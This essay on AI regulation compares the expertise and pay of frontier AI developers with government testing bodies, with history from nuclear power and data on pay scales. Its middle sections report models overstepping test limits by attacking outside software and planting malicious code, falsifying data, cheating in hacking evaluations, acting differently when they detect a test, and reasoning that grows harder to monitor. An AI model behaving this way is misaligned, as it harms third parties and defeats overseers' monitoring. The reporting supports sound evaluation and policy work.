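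The government also had expertise in the science. The NIH employed molecular biologists in its own laboratories, and one of them, Maxine Singer, helped organise Asilomar. The NIH also funded much of the research, so it could require grant recipients to follow its guidelines. This requirement did not cover private companies, which followed the guidelines only voluntarily.

### Nuclear power: the government knows first

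In the early years of nuclear power, the US government generally knew more about the technology than private companies did. It secretly built the first reactors during the Second World War. In 1946, Congress gave a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of nearly all reactors and nuclear fuel, and made most of the relevant knowledge secret by law. Companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric learned the technology largely as government contractors. Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

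An American electricity company that applied for a reactor licence in the 1950s dealt with a regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, that had already designed and run reactors itself. In 1954, the commission's scientists deliberately destroyed a small reactor in Idaho to see how it would fail. The first full-scale civilian nuclear plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor that the commission owned and the navy's reactor programme had developed.

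The commission's expertise did not guarantee good decisions. In 1956, its own safety advisers told it that there was not enough information to be sure a novel type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission knew more than the company, but neither had that information. The commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, let construction go ahead. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped.

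The government's lead also shrank. During the 1960s, manufacturers began selling reactors several times larger than any in operation, so the commission's staff had to judge them from calculations instead of experience.

In both cases, the government had paid for much of the early work and employed people who understood it. Private investors have paid for most of frontier AI, so the premise fits it better. To be in the Atomic Energy Commission's position, a government would have to build frontier models itself.

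### What frontier AI companies keep to themselves

Anthropic did not disclose the parameter counts, architecture, training data, or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 when it released them in 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that AI companies had published most of their research until about five years earlier. Outside researchers at that time understood how the most advanced systems worked and could audit them better. Krueger wants independent experts to be able to test a model and to see how the company trained it, what data the company used, and how the company monitors people's use of the model.

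Companies say much more about how their models behave. With each major release they publish a system card, which reports the company's own tests and often those of outsiders. Regulators can read it, but the company decides what goes in, and some tests are possible only inside the company. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. In it, the new model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

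Some models never reach the public. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Independent researchers could not study it as they would a public model, although the British government's testing body, UK AISI, evaluated its hacking ability.

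Companies may also use a model internally before anyone outside knows it exists. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies could do this for long periods to speed up their own research, without regulators knowing. OpenAI requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use it, but at that stage the developer is in effect regulating itself.

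Computing power widens the skills gap. Training a frontier model takes more of it than most public bodies can buy, and testing one can also take a lot. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, score higher when testers let them use more computing power. An agency that can afford only short tests may therefore underestimate a model's abilities. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and it also reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

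### Where companies depend on outsiders

AI companies often have to ask outsiders about the hazards of their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, describes a test of whether the model could design DNA sequences better than a freely available program. The company consulted its own experts and surveyed 20 independent ones to decide what score should cause concern. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, ran further tests and concluded that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, used the model to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let people with read-only access to a database change or delete its contents.

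Some knowledge of hazards is classified, so a company can't get it just by hiring a consultant. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A company therefore needs cleared staff and government permission to lawfully check whether its model's answer about building a nuclear bomb is right. In 2025, Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees the weapons laboratories.

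In October 2024, the AI Security Institute said one reason for governments to test models themselves is that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. The public cannot easily check how much difference this information makes, because the most sensitive results also stay secret. But governments don't have to match industry salaries to keep this advantage, since a company can't get the information by hiring more AI researchers.

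Neither developers nor regulators know much yet about AI's effects across society, but developers are best placed to observe them. They can see how people use their products, and Krueger points out that they have a strong incentive to look, because it helps them make money. Government researchers have found other ways to study these effects. UK AISI analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, to learn what tasks people give the agents, and ran large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds.

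### What government testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, regularly discovers things about models that their developers had missed, so developers lack a significant part of the relevant knowledge. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on every request in a category. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious hacking questions that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

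In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies then dealt with before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the number in the dozens in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A minister has reasons to praise a government body, so the companies' own documents are better evidence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

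Neither 2026 card lists any flaws found by CAISI, the American testing body, even though Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. This absence is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because it has found such flaws before. In 2025, early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they later discovered new vulnerabilities in it, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

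UK AISI has also found a model behaving dangerously without being asked to. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a set of simulations, and according to OpenAI's system card, the model sometimes attacked software outside the exercise, inventing identities and making honest contributions to a project so that its developers would later accept malicious code. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's tests had shown Astra to be better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that it made such attacks more often in the simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be right, since the situations differed. Astra also sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation, so it might not do the same in reality.

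*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes an earlier evaluation that affected real people. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a genuine open-source project, but a person rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the company's safeguards. It plainly did not expect what happened, so the episode shows that both sides were ignorant of some risks as well as that testers can discover them.

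These discoveries have some limits as evidence against the premise. A tester needs to find only one flaw in a safeguard, while the developer has to fix them all, so UK AISI could be excellent at breaking safeguards and still unable to design better ones. Some of its findings also depended on what companies chose to show it. In 2025, Anthropic gave government testers versions of its systems from several stages of development, along with internal security information and data on its safeguards.

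The companies can also withhold this access. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days, but that the institute has no legal power to demand it. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

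The evidence from UK AISI therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. Companies have nearly all the facts about their models' design and training, and can decide who else gets them. But they are not the only ones with the skill to test models, and a capable public body can learn things about a model that its developer does not know.

### What nobody yet knows about frontier models

Even the developers cannot answer some of the most important safety questions about their models. One way to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. The company was still investigating why, and warned that if the trend continued, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to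 detect many forms of misbehaviour.

Outside testers did not have the answer either. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. More staff and time would have helped Apollo, but everyone who tests models, including developers, faces the research problem of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

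The same problem affects tests of what models can do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature". Companies' own conduct suggests that this uncertainty is real, although they might exaggerate it to delay regulation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI had disclosed its own incident weeks earlier.

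The argument that developers know more than regulators about a new technology is weakest on the size of the risk. Developers may be better placed to investigate the risk, but at present they cannot tell a regulator how large it is, and neither could an engineer the regulator hired away from them.

### How the gap narrows as a technology matures

Developers of older technologies lost much of their lead over regulators as knowledge spread. Scientists published their findings, and engineers wrote good practice into standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, for example, issued its first boiler code in the 1910s, after decades of deadly explosions. An inspector could then check a boiler against the code without being able to design one. Accidents also produced public evidence, and staff took their skills with them when they moved between companies, universities and government.

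Even in a mature industry, a new design can again leave regulators knowing less than the manufacturer. For example, regulators did not fully understand the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

According to Krueger, AI companies once shared most of their research and now share little. Models with public weights partly make up for this, because any agency can examine their inner workings without asking permission. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An agency can therefore use open-weight models to study roughly what a frontier model could do half a year ago, but not how a particular company's newest model will behave.

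Standards are at an early stage. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models. All the policies covered in the original 2024 edition set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra precautions. An inspector could use such a policy to check whether a company had kept its own promises, but not whether the thresholds were in the right place. In July 2026, an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul to work on best practice for evaluations, and was still listing open questions about measurement. Three months later, UK AISI published its own view of which technical practices companies most urgently needed.

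There is little accident data so far, and much of it comes from tests. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, which should add to this data. UK AISI published an account of its incident with Mythos 5 and later an analysis of what went wrong, as an air accident investigator would. Aviation has benefited from such reports because aircraft stay in service for decades, so the lessons from one crash apply to thousands of later flights. Lessons about one AI model may not hold for the next. Ticong reports that Anthropic's simulations produced severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs with Mythos 5 but about 30% with Mythos 5.1.

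Some specialists do move into government. UK AISI recruited senior people from Google DeepMind in its first months, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Scherer's worry that experts on one generation of AI may struggle with the next applies to them too. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and OpenAI had not yet identified why. A specialist who left OpenAI in the spring would not have known about this problem, despite knowing a lot about training models.

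## How large the pay gap is for AI specialists

In 2026, most American agencies could pay a specialist no more than $197,200 a year. Industry probably pays someone who has just finished a PhD two or three times what an agency may pay them, and it pays an experienced researcher five times as much or more. Most of the difference comes from equity, meaning shares, options or stock units. Anthropic was spending about $1.3 million a year per employee in 2026, 6.5 times the agencies' limit, but that average covers everyone at the company, not only specialists.

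### What governments can pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal employees, has 15 grades of ten steps each. Employees also receive a supplement that is larger in expensive cities. By law, salary and supplement together cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists level IV at $197,200, up from $195,200 in 2025.

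Because of the cap, steps at the top of the scale pay the same amount. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which applies to staff around Dallas, grade 15 starts at $160,836 and rises by about $5,400 a step, but the last three steps all pay $197,200. In San Francisco, where the supplement is larger, grade 15 reaches the cap at the third step.

Another limit covers everything an employee receives in a year, including bonuses. It is $253,100 for 2026, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, a memo from OPM's director (Kupor, 2025). It was $250,600 in 2025.

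In December 2025, CAISI advertised for a research scientist to design and run evaluations of AI systems. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary from $120,579 up to that year's cap of $195,200. The job was in either Washington or San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

Britain uses an allowance to pay technical specialists more than its ordinary pay scales permit. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, plus pension contributions. The top figure combined a normal civil service salary of about £69,000 with an allowance of about £76,000 for technical skill. At that year's exchange rates, £145,000 was close to the American cap. Public salaries of £150,000 or more had long needed a Treasury minister's approval, which may explain why the range stopped at £145,000.

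The EU AI Office pays most of its technical staff less. In 2024, the European Commission recruited technology specialists for the office as contract agents, on basic pay of roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month. They pay EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from another country usually receive 16% more. The Commission offered about €13,500 to €15,000 a month for a lead scientific adviser.

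### What AI companies pay

Anthropic had to publish its staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $1.7 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month. The unrounded figures give about $322,000 per employee for the quarter, or $1.3 million a year at the same rate. The annual figure is 6.6 times the 2025 cap and 6.5 times the 2026 cap.

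Equity accounted for $1.1 billion of the quarter's total, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's reporting. The other $600 million comes to about $450,000 per employee a year, so even without equity, Anthropic spends more than twice the federal cap on each employee.

OpenAI granted its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in equity in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That was about six times the average at Google when it went public, after adjusting for inflation. Many OpenAI jobs also start at salaries above $200,000, so a new employee can earn more than the federal pay cap in salary alone.

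The best estimate for researchers comes from *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. The think tank found that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive total pay of twice the federal cap, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. It had a reason to stress the gap, because it was proposing a new laboratory that could pay more than an agency. But its estimates are lower than the averages at Anthropic and OpenAI, probably because it was describing AI companies in general.

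| | Pay per year | Multiple of the 2026 cap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI research scientist, posted range | $120,579–$195,200 | 0.6–1.0 |
| New PhD at an AI company | about $390,000 | 2 |
| Anthropic average without equity | about $450,000 | 2.3 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | about $1 million or more | 5 or more |
| Anthropic average with equity | about $1.3 million | 6.5 |
| OpenAI average, equity only (2025) | $1.5 million | 7.6 |

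An agency would not necessarily pay a new PhD the maximum, though. $390,000 is more than three times the bottom of CAISI's range.

### What the averages hide

Anthropic's average pay figure includes lawyers, salespeople and recruiters. An agency that tests AI models wants mostly researchers and security engineers, who probably earn more, but the company has not published their pay separately.

The $1.3 million also includes benefits and payroll taxes, whereas the federal cap applies only to salary. If pension contributions, health insurance and payroll taxes add 35% to a federal salary, an employee paid at the cap costs the government about $266,000. Anthropic's average cost per employee is 4.8 times that, or 1.7 times if equity is excluded.

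Anthropic's rapid growth has the opposite effect. Its staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so fewer people were paid for the whole quarter than the 5,300 employed on its last day. Dividing by 5,300 therefore understates the average.

Accounting rules can make private-sector pay look even lower. A company records an equity award at its value on the day of the grant and spreads that cost over the years the employee must stay to earn it. If the share price later rises tenfold, the employee's gain never appears in the company's staff costs.

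Anthropic's options show how large the difference can be. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic's employees could buy shares at $2.91 on average, and the company priced its shares at $83 at its IPO. An employee with 100,000 options at that average price could pay $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million. Companies usually set an option's price at the share's value when they grant it, and an option is never worth more than the share. Anthropic would therefore have recorded a cost of no more than about $291,000 for those options.

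Some figures published at the time of the share sale were instead too high. Valuing all the outstanding options and stock units at $83 each gives a total of $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) warns that this average does not describe any employee's actual holdings. The average also ignores taxes and the $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options, though subtracting the $5.2 billion would lower it by only about $1 million.

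Unequal holdings distort the average far more. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and 600 early employees more than $100 million. If that is right, the typical employee held around $10 million or less. The $43.9 million also reflects several years of awards and a steep rise in the share price, so it is not comparable to one year's government salary.

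### Why equity matters beyond its size

Someone who already works at an AI company may lose far more by leaving than a year's difference in pay. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and people who leave usually forfeit whatever has not vested. Suppose an engineer receives stock units worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest each year. An engineer who leaves for an agency after one year gives up $3 million at the original share price, or $30 million if the shares have risen tenfold since the grant.

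When Anthropic went public, its employees held about 1.03 billion unvested stock units, according to EconoTimes. At $83 each, the units were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million per employee. That average is more than 80 years' pay at the federal cap, although a few people may hold much of the stock.

Some specialists leave despite the high pay. Kabir reports that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package said to be worth more than $1 billion left after a year. Companies have begun to give new employees ownership of their shares sooner. New employees usually wait 12 months before any equity vests. OpenAI halved that wait in April 2025 and had ended it by December, according to Fortune's *Amid talent war OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). An OpenAI employee who leaves for government in the first year therefore keeps some equity but gives up the rest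 of the award.

A company could let people who join the government keep their unvested equity, as several Wall Street banks have done. US ethics law makes this difficult to arrange for one person. A company may not pay someone for doing a government job. If it makes a special payment of more than $10,000 to an employee who is leaving for government, that person must generally stay out of matters involving the company for two years. The two-year rule does not apply if the payment comes from an established plan.

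Vested shares create a conflict of interest. It is a crime for US federal employees to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. In a matter involving a particular company, the rules exempt up to $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. A CAISI scientist with $1 million in Anthropic stock would therefore have to sell it, obtain a waiver or stay out of any evaluation of Anthropic's models. A scientist who stayed out could not use much of the knowledge they were hired for.

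Government employees who have to sell shares can face a large tax bill, but the Office of Government Ethics can let them postpone it by issuing a certificate of divestiture. If an employee obtains the certificate before the sale and puts the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days, they owe no capital gains tax until they sell those investments. For a researcher whose shares cost $500,000 and sell for $10 million, the certificate postpones about $2.3 million of tax at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Henry Paulson sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares under this rule when he left the bank to become Treasury secretary in 2006.

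The relief does not cover the income tax due when stock units vest, or help employees who cannot yet sell their stock. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% after it reports its 2026 earnings. An employee bound by those limits who joined CAISI in December 2026 could not have sold enough to end the conflict. After selling, however, they might be rich enough not to mind a government salary.

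### How unusual the gap is

Highly educated people generally earn less in the federal government than in the private sector. An April 2024 Congressional Budget Office report compared federal and private pay in 2022, adjusting for differences in occupation, experience, location and other characteristics. Federal employees with a doctorate or professional degree earned 29% less in wages than similar private employees, and 22% less when benefits were included. Those with only a bachelor's degree earned 10% less in wages, while those with no more than a high school education earned 17% more.

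A 29% shortfall means that the private employee earns about 1.4 times as much. Industry pays a new AI PhD at least twice as much as an agency can, and a senior researcher five times as much or more. The comparison is rough because the Congressional Budget Office used federal employees' actual earnings, while the AI figures use the most an agency can normally pay. Using actual federal salaries would make the gap in AI look larger.

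Agencies are used to recruiting lawyers, doctors and economists who could earn somewhat more elsewhere, and can offer them secure jobs and good pensions to compensate. A pension worth tens of thousands of dollars a year offsets much of a $60,000 pay gap, but very little of a $1 million one.

### Legal ways round the cap

US agencies have several ways to offer more than an ordinary General Schedule salary, each with its own limit.

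| Route | Most an agency can pay in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Special rates | $197,200 | The ordinary cap still applies |
| Recruitment bonus | $253,100 in total | The recruit must agree to stay for a set period |
| Senior scientific post | $228,000 salary, $292,300 in total | OPM must have certified the agency's appraisal system |
| Critical position pay | $253,100 salary | 800 positions across the government |
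| Critical position pay approved by the president | No fixed limit | Rare |

Special rates are higher pay scales that OPM sets for jobs the government has trouble filling. They can help an agency recruit junior programmers, but they can't raise the pay of someone already at the cap.

Agencies can raise pay further with recruitment bonuses, usually of up to 25% of salary for each year the recruit agrees to stay, for a maximum of four years. Someone with a salary of $197,200 could receive another $49,300 a year, for a total of $246,500. In some cases the agency can offer 50%, or $98,600, but the annual limit on total pay allows only $55,900 of that to be paid in the same year. The recruit must wait until the next year for the rest.

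Critical position pay is for jobs that require expertise of "an extremely high level" and are critical to an important part of an agency's work. OPM's *Critical Position Pay* adds that an agency can use it only as needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. Until recently, the salary usually could not exceed $228,000, or $253,100 in exceptional circumstances. OPM removed some of these restrictions in August 2026, and Kupor, in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, encourages agencies to make full use of the authority. The union NAGE lists cybersecurity, information technology, data and research among the fields OPM has suggested for this pay.

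Even $253,100 is well below the roughly $390,000 that a new PhD can earn in industry. OPM acknowledges in *Critical Pay Critical Talent and Critical Minerals* (2026) that the limit has not kept up with private pay for some exceptional skills. The president can approve higher salaries, and in 2026 the government cleared salaries of $400,000 for experts in critical minerals, according to FedManager's *Federal Agencies Get Green Light for $400K Pay*. An AI agency with the same permission could match industry's offer to a new PhD, but not to a senior researcher.

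People paid above the ordinary cap face an extra restriction when they leave government. According to Kupor's January memo, it applies to senior scientific staff and anyone else with a salary of at least $197,220, which is $20 above the General Schedule cap. For a year after leaving, they may not try to influence their old agency on behalf of a new employer. During that year, a scientist could return to research at an AI company but could not argue the company's case to CAISI.

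Congress can also exempt a whole agency from the General Schedule, as it has done for the main financial regulators. The cost would be small by government standards. Paying 50 specialists $450,000 each, about what Anthropic spends per employee excluding equity, would cost roughly $13 million a year more than paying them the cap. Matching the $1.3 million average would cost about $55 million a year more than the cap. Paying this much would be harder politically, because each specialist would earn more than the president, whose salary is $400,000. The companies could also respond by raising their own offers, since Anthropic's staff costs, for example, were only about 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

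## Whether higher pay brings specialists into agencies and keeps them there

The pay gap shows what a specialist gives up by working for an agency, but not how many specialists would refuse to work for one or how many more would accept if agencies paid better. Many people take jobs that pay less than they could earn elsewhere because the work seems useful, leaves them more freedom or will help them later in their careers. Recruitment experiments and the history of the US financial regulators, which Congress exempted from the General Schedule, suggest that higher pay helps agencies recruit and keep staff. It is much less clear that higher pay makes agencies better at regulating.

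### Why a more attractive job can get less skilled workers

If someone values public service at $50,000 a year, an agency can pay them $50,000 less than a company would and still hire them. So low pay alone doesn't prove that an agency has worse staff. But *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) shows that an agency could end up with less skilled staff because people like working there.

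In their model, skilled and less skilled workers choose between a bank and a regulatory agency. In one numerical example, a skilled worker succeeds at a task two times in three and a less skilled worker one time in three, in either job. Each success earns a bank 300. Competition forces banks to pay workers everything they bring in, so skilled bankers earn 200 on average and less skilled ones 100. Everyone values a job in regulation at 50 more than a job in banking, even after counting what a banker might gain from fraud. The agency can therefore hire skilled workers for 150 and less skilled ones for 50.

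A skilled worker costs this agency three times as much as a less skilled one but completes only twice as many successful investigations. With a budget of 1,500, the agency could hire 10 skilled workers, who would complete 6.7, or 30 less skilled workers, who would complete 10. As a result, "the better job gets the worse workers", in Bond and Glode's words, and the agency hires skilled workers only if it runs out of less skilled ones.

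The table extends their example to two other cases.

| Case | Agency must pay (skilled / less skilled) | Successful investigations by skilled staff | Successful investigations by less skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers prefer the agency by 50 | 150 / 50 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Workers prefer the agency by 50, but bank pay doubles | 350 / 150 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Workers prefer the bank by 50 | 250 / 150 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

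When bank pay doubles, the pay needed to hire a less skilled regulator triples, because the value people place on public service does not rise with bank pay. The same budget then funds only a third as many investigations. Bond and Glode conclude that agencies lose staff in a financial boom, starting with the most skilled, and that bankers misbehave more as a result.

If workers prefer the bank, the agency has to pay more than the bank does. A skilled worker then costs only 1.7 times as much as a less skilled one and still achieves twice as much, so the agency does best by hiring a few skilled workers. Bond and Glode suggest that this may describe the police, who on their theory should be more skilled than the criminals they pursue. A legal pay limit of 200 would force the agency to hire less skilled workers, even though skilled ones would be better value.

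Bond and Glode's model gives a reason to doubt that pay limits keep skilled people out of agencies. If people prefer working in regulation, an agency free to pay any salary would still choose cheaper, less skilled staff. With a bigger budget, it would hire more of them, and it would start hiring skilled workers only after it had employed all the others. Bond and Glode consider this an efficient use of a given budget.

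Bond and Glode acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how easily less skilled workers can replace skilled ones. Thirty bank examiners may review more files than ten better ones, but thirty programmers who cannot find a flaw in an AI model's safeguards cannot replace one who can. They also start from a widespread belief that regulators are less able than bankers, and do not measure anyone's ability.

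Skill in their model is general ability, which is equally useful in either job. Knowledge of one industry creates a different problem, which the political scientist Nolan McCarty examines in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013). An agency's staff can work out for themselves what a rule would do in a simple industry, but most people who understand a complex one, such as modern finance, learned it by working there. The agency has to get its information, and often its recruits, from the firms it regulates. Those firms will cooperate more readily if its rules suit them, so policy can move towards what they want even if nobody takes a bribe. A legislature that foresees this may prefer a crude rule that requires little expertise, or no regulation at all.

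Higher pay would only partly solve McCarty's problem. It could help an agency hire people from the industry, but they would bring the industry's assumptions as well as its knowledge. It could also help the agency keep its own staff long enough to learn the business independently, so retention matters as much as recruitment.

### Experiments with pay and recruitment

Some officials fear that higher pay would fill public jobs with people who care mainly about money. Economists have tested this during recruitment drives in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia.

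In 2011, the Mexican government recruited 350 people to improve public services in some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used this recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. They randomly chose 65 of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500. The other 41 sites advertised 3,750 pesos for the same job.

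*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a trial summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the higher wage attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. These applicants also scored slightly higher on a measure of commitment to public service. Of the people offered a job, 43% accepted at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. At the lower wage, people were much less likely to accept a job in a very poor municipality, but at the higher wage the municipality's poverty made no difference.

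Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that a 10% higher wage would increase the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%. They did not measure how well the recruits worked, so their experiment shows that higher pay improved the pool of applicants but not whether it improved the service.

The economist Erika Deserranno got a less encouraging result in Uganda, reported in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019). She worked with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation that was recruiting women as part-time health workers in their own villages. Their earnings varied so widely that leaflets could truthfully give very different figures for the same job. Some mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59) a month, some up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000.

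The leaflets with the highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But they put off women who had previously volunteered in health care. Women who saw the highest figure were more likely to think that the job was more about making money than helping the community. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, recruits who had seen the highest figure were 72% more likely to quit within two years than those who had seen the lowest, and they carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Disappointment may explain some of the resignations, because few health workers earned close to 200,000 shillings. BRAC has since played down the money when it recruits.

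The Zambian experiment followed recruits into their jobs and measured their patients' health. In 2010, the government was creating a civil service job for health workers in remote areas. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues arranged for recruitment posters to stress promotion to better-paid posts, such as nurse or doctor, in some districts and serving the community in others. Once hired, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work likely came from who had applied rather than from incentives on the job.

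The career posters attracted applicants who cared less about others on average. But the most talented of them cared as much as the most talented applicants in the other districts, and selection panels mostly chose talented people. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%.

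Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to the other jobs applicants could get. A talented person usually has better-paid options, so one who still applies for a modest public job probably cares a great deal about the work. Better prospects in the public job attract more talented people, and an agency that picks the best applicants need not sacrifice motivation, though one that chose at random might.

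The same reasoning holds for an AI researcher who could earn $1 million but applies to an agency that pays a fifth of that. The researcher is unlikely to be there for the money, and would not become less committed if the agency doubled the salary. The higher salary would also attract people with weaker motives. An agency that knew how to recognise talent could turn them down, but one with few experts may not know how. The Ugandan problem seems less likely to arise, because AI specialists can find out what a testing body does without guessing from the salary.

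### What happened when financial regulators could pay more

Congress has already tried something similar to a pay exemption for an AI agency. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of American lenders failed, a 1989 law let the main bank regulators set their own pay. The law also directed them to keep pay broadly in line with one another's so that they would not compete for staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, stayed on the General Schedule until January 2002, when a law gave it the same freedom and let it raise some salaries to the level of federal bank examiners', as the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity* explains.

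The SEC had described its staffing as a crisis. According to *Pay Parity Implementation*, the plan it sent to Congress in 2002, bank regulators were paying up to 40% more for nearly identical work. More than 1,300 employees had left the SEC in four years, equal to over 40% of its staff. Private employers had offered departing senior lawyers $185,000 to $250,000, roughly one and a half to two times the federal pay cap at the time. Most of the law students the agency offered jobs in late 2001 turned them down, often because they could not repay their student loans on the salary. The SEC was asking for money and had reason to emphasise pay, but its turnover figures support its case.

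| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Government-wide turnover | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.6% | 7.8% | |
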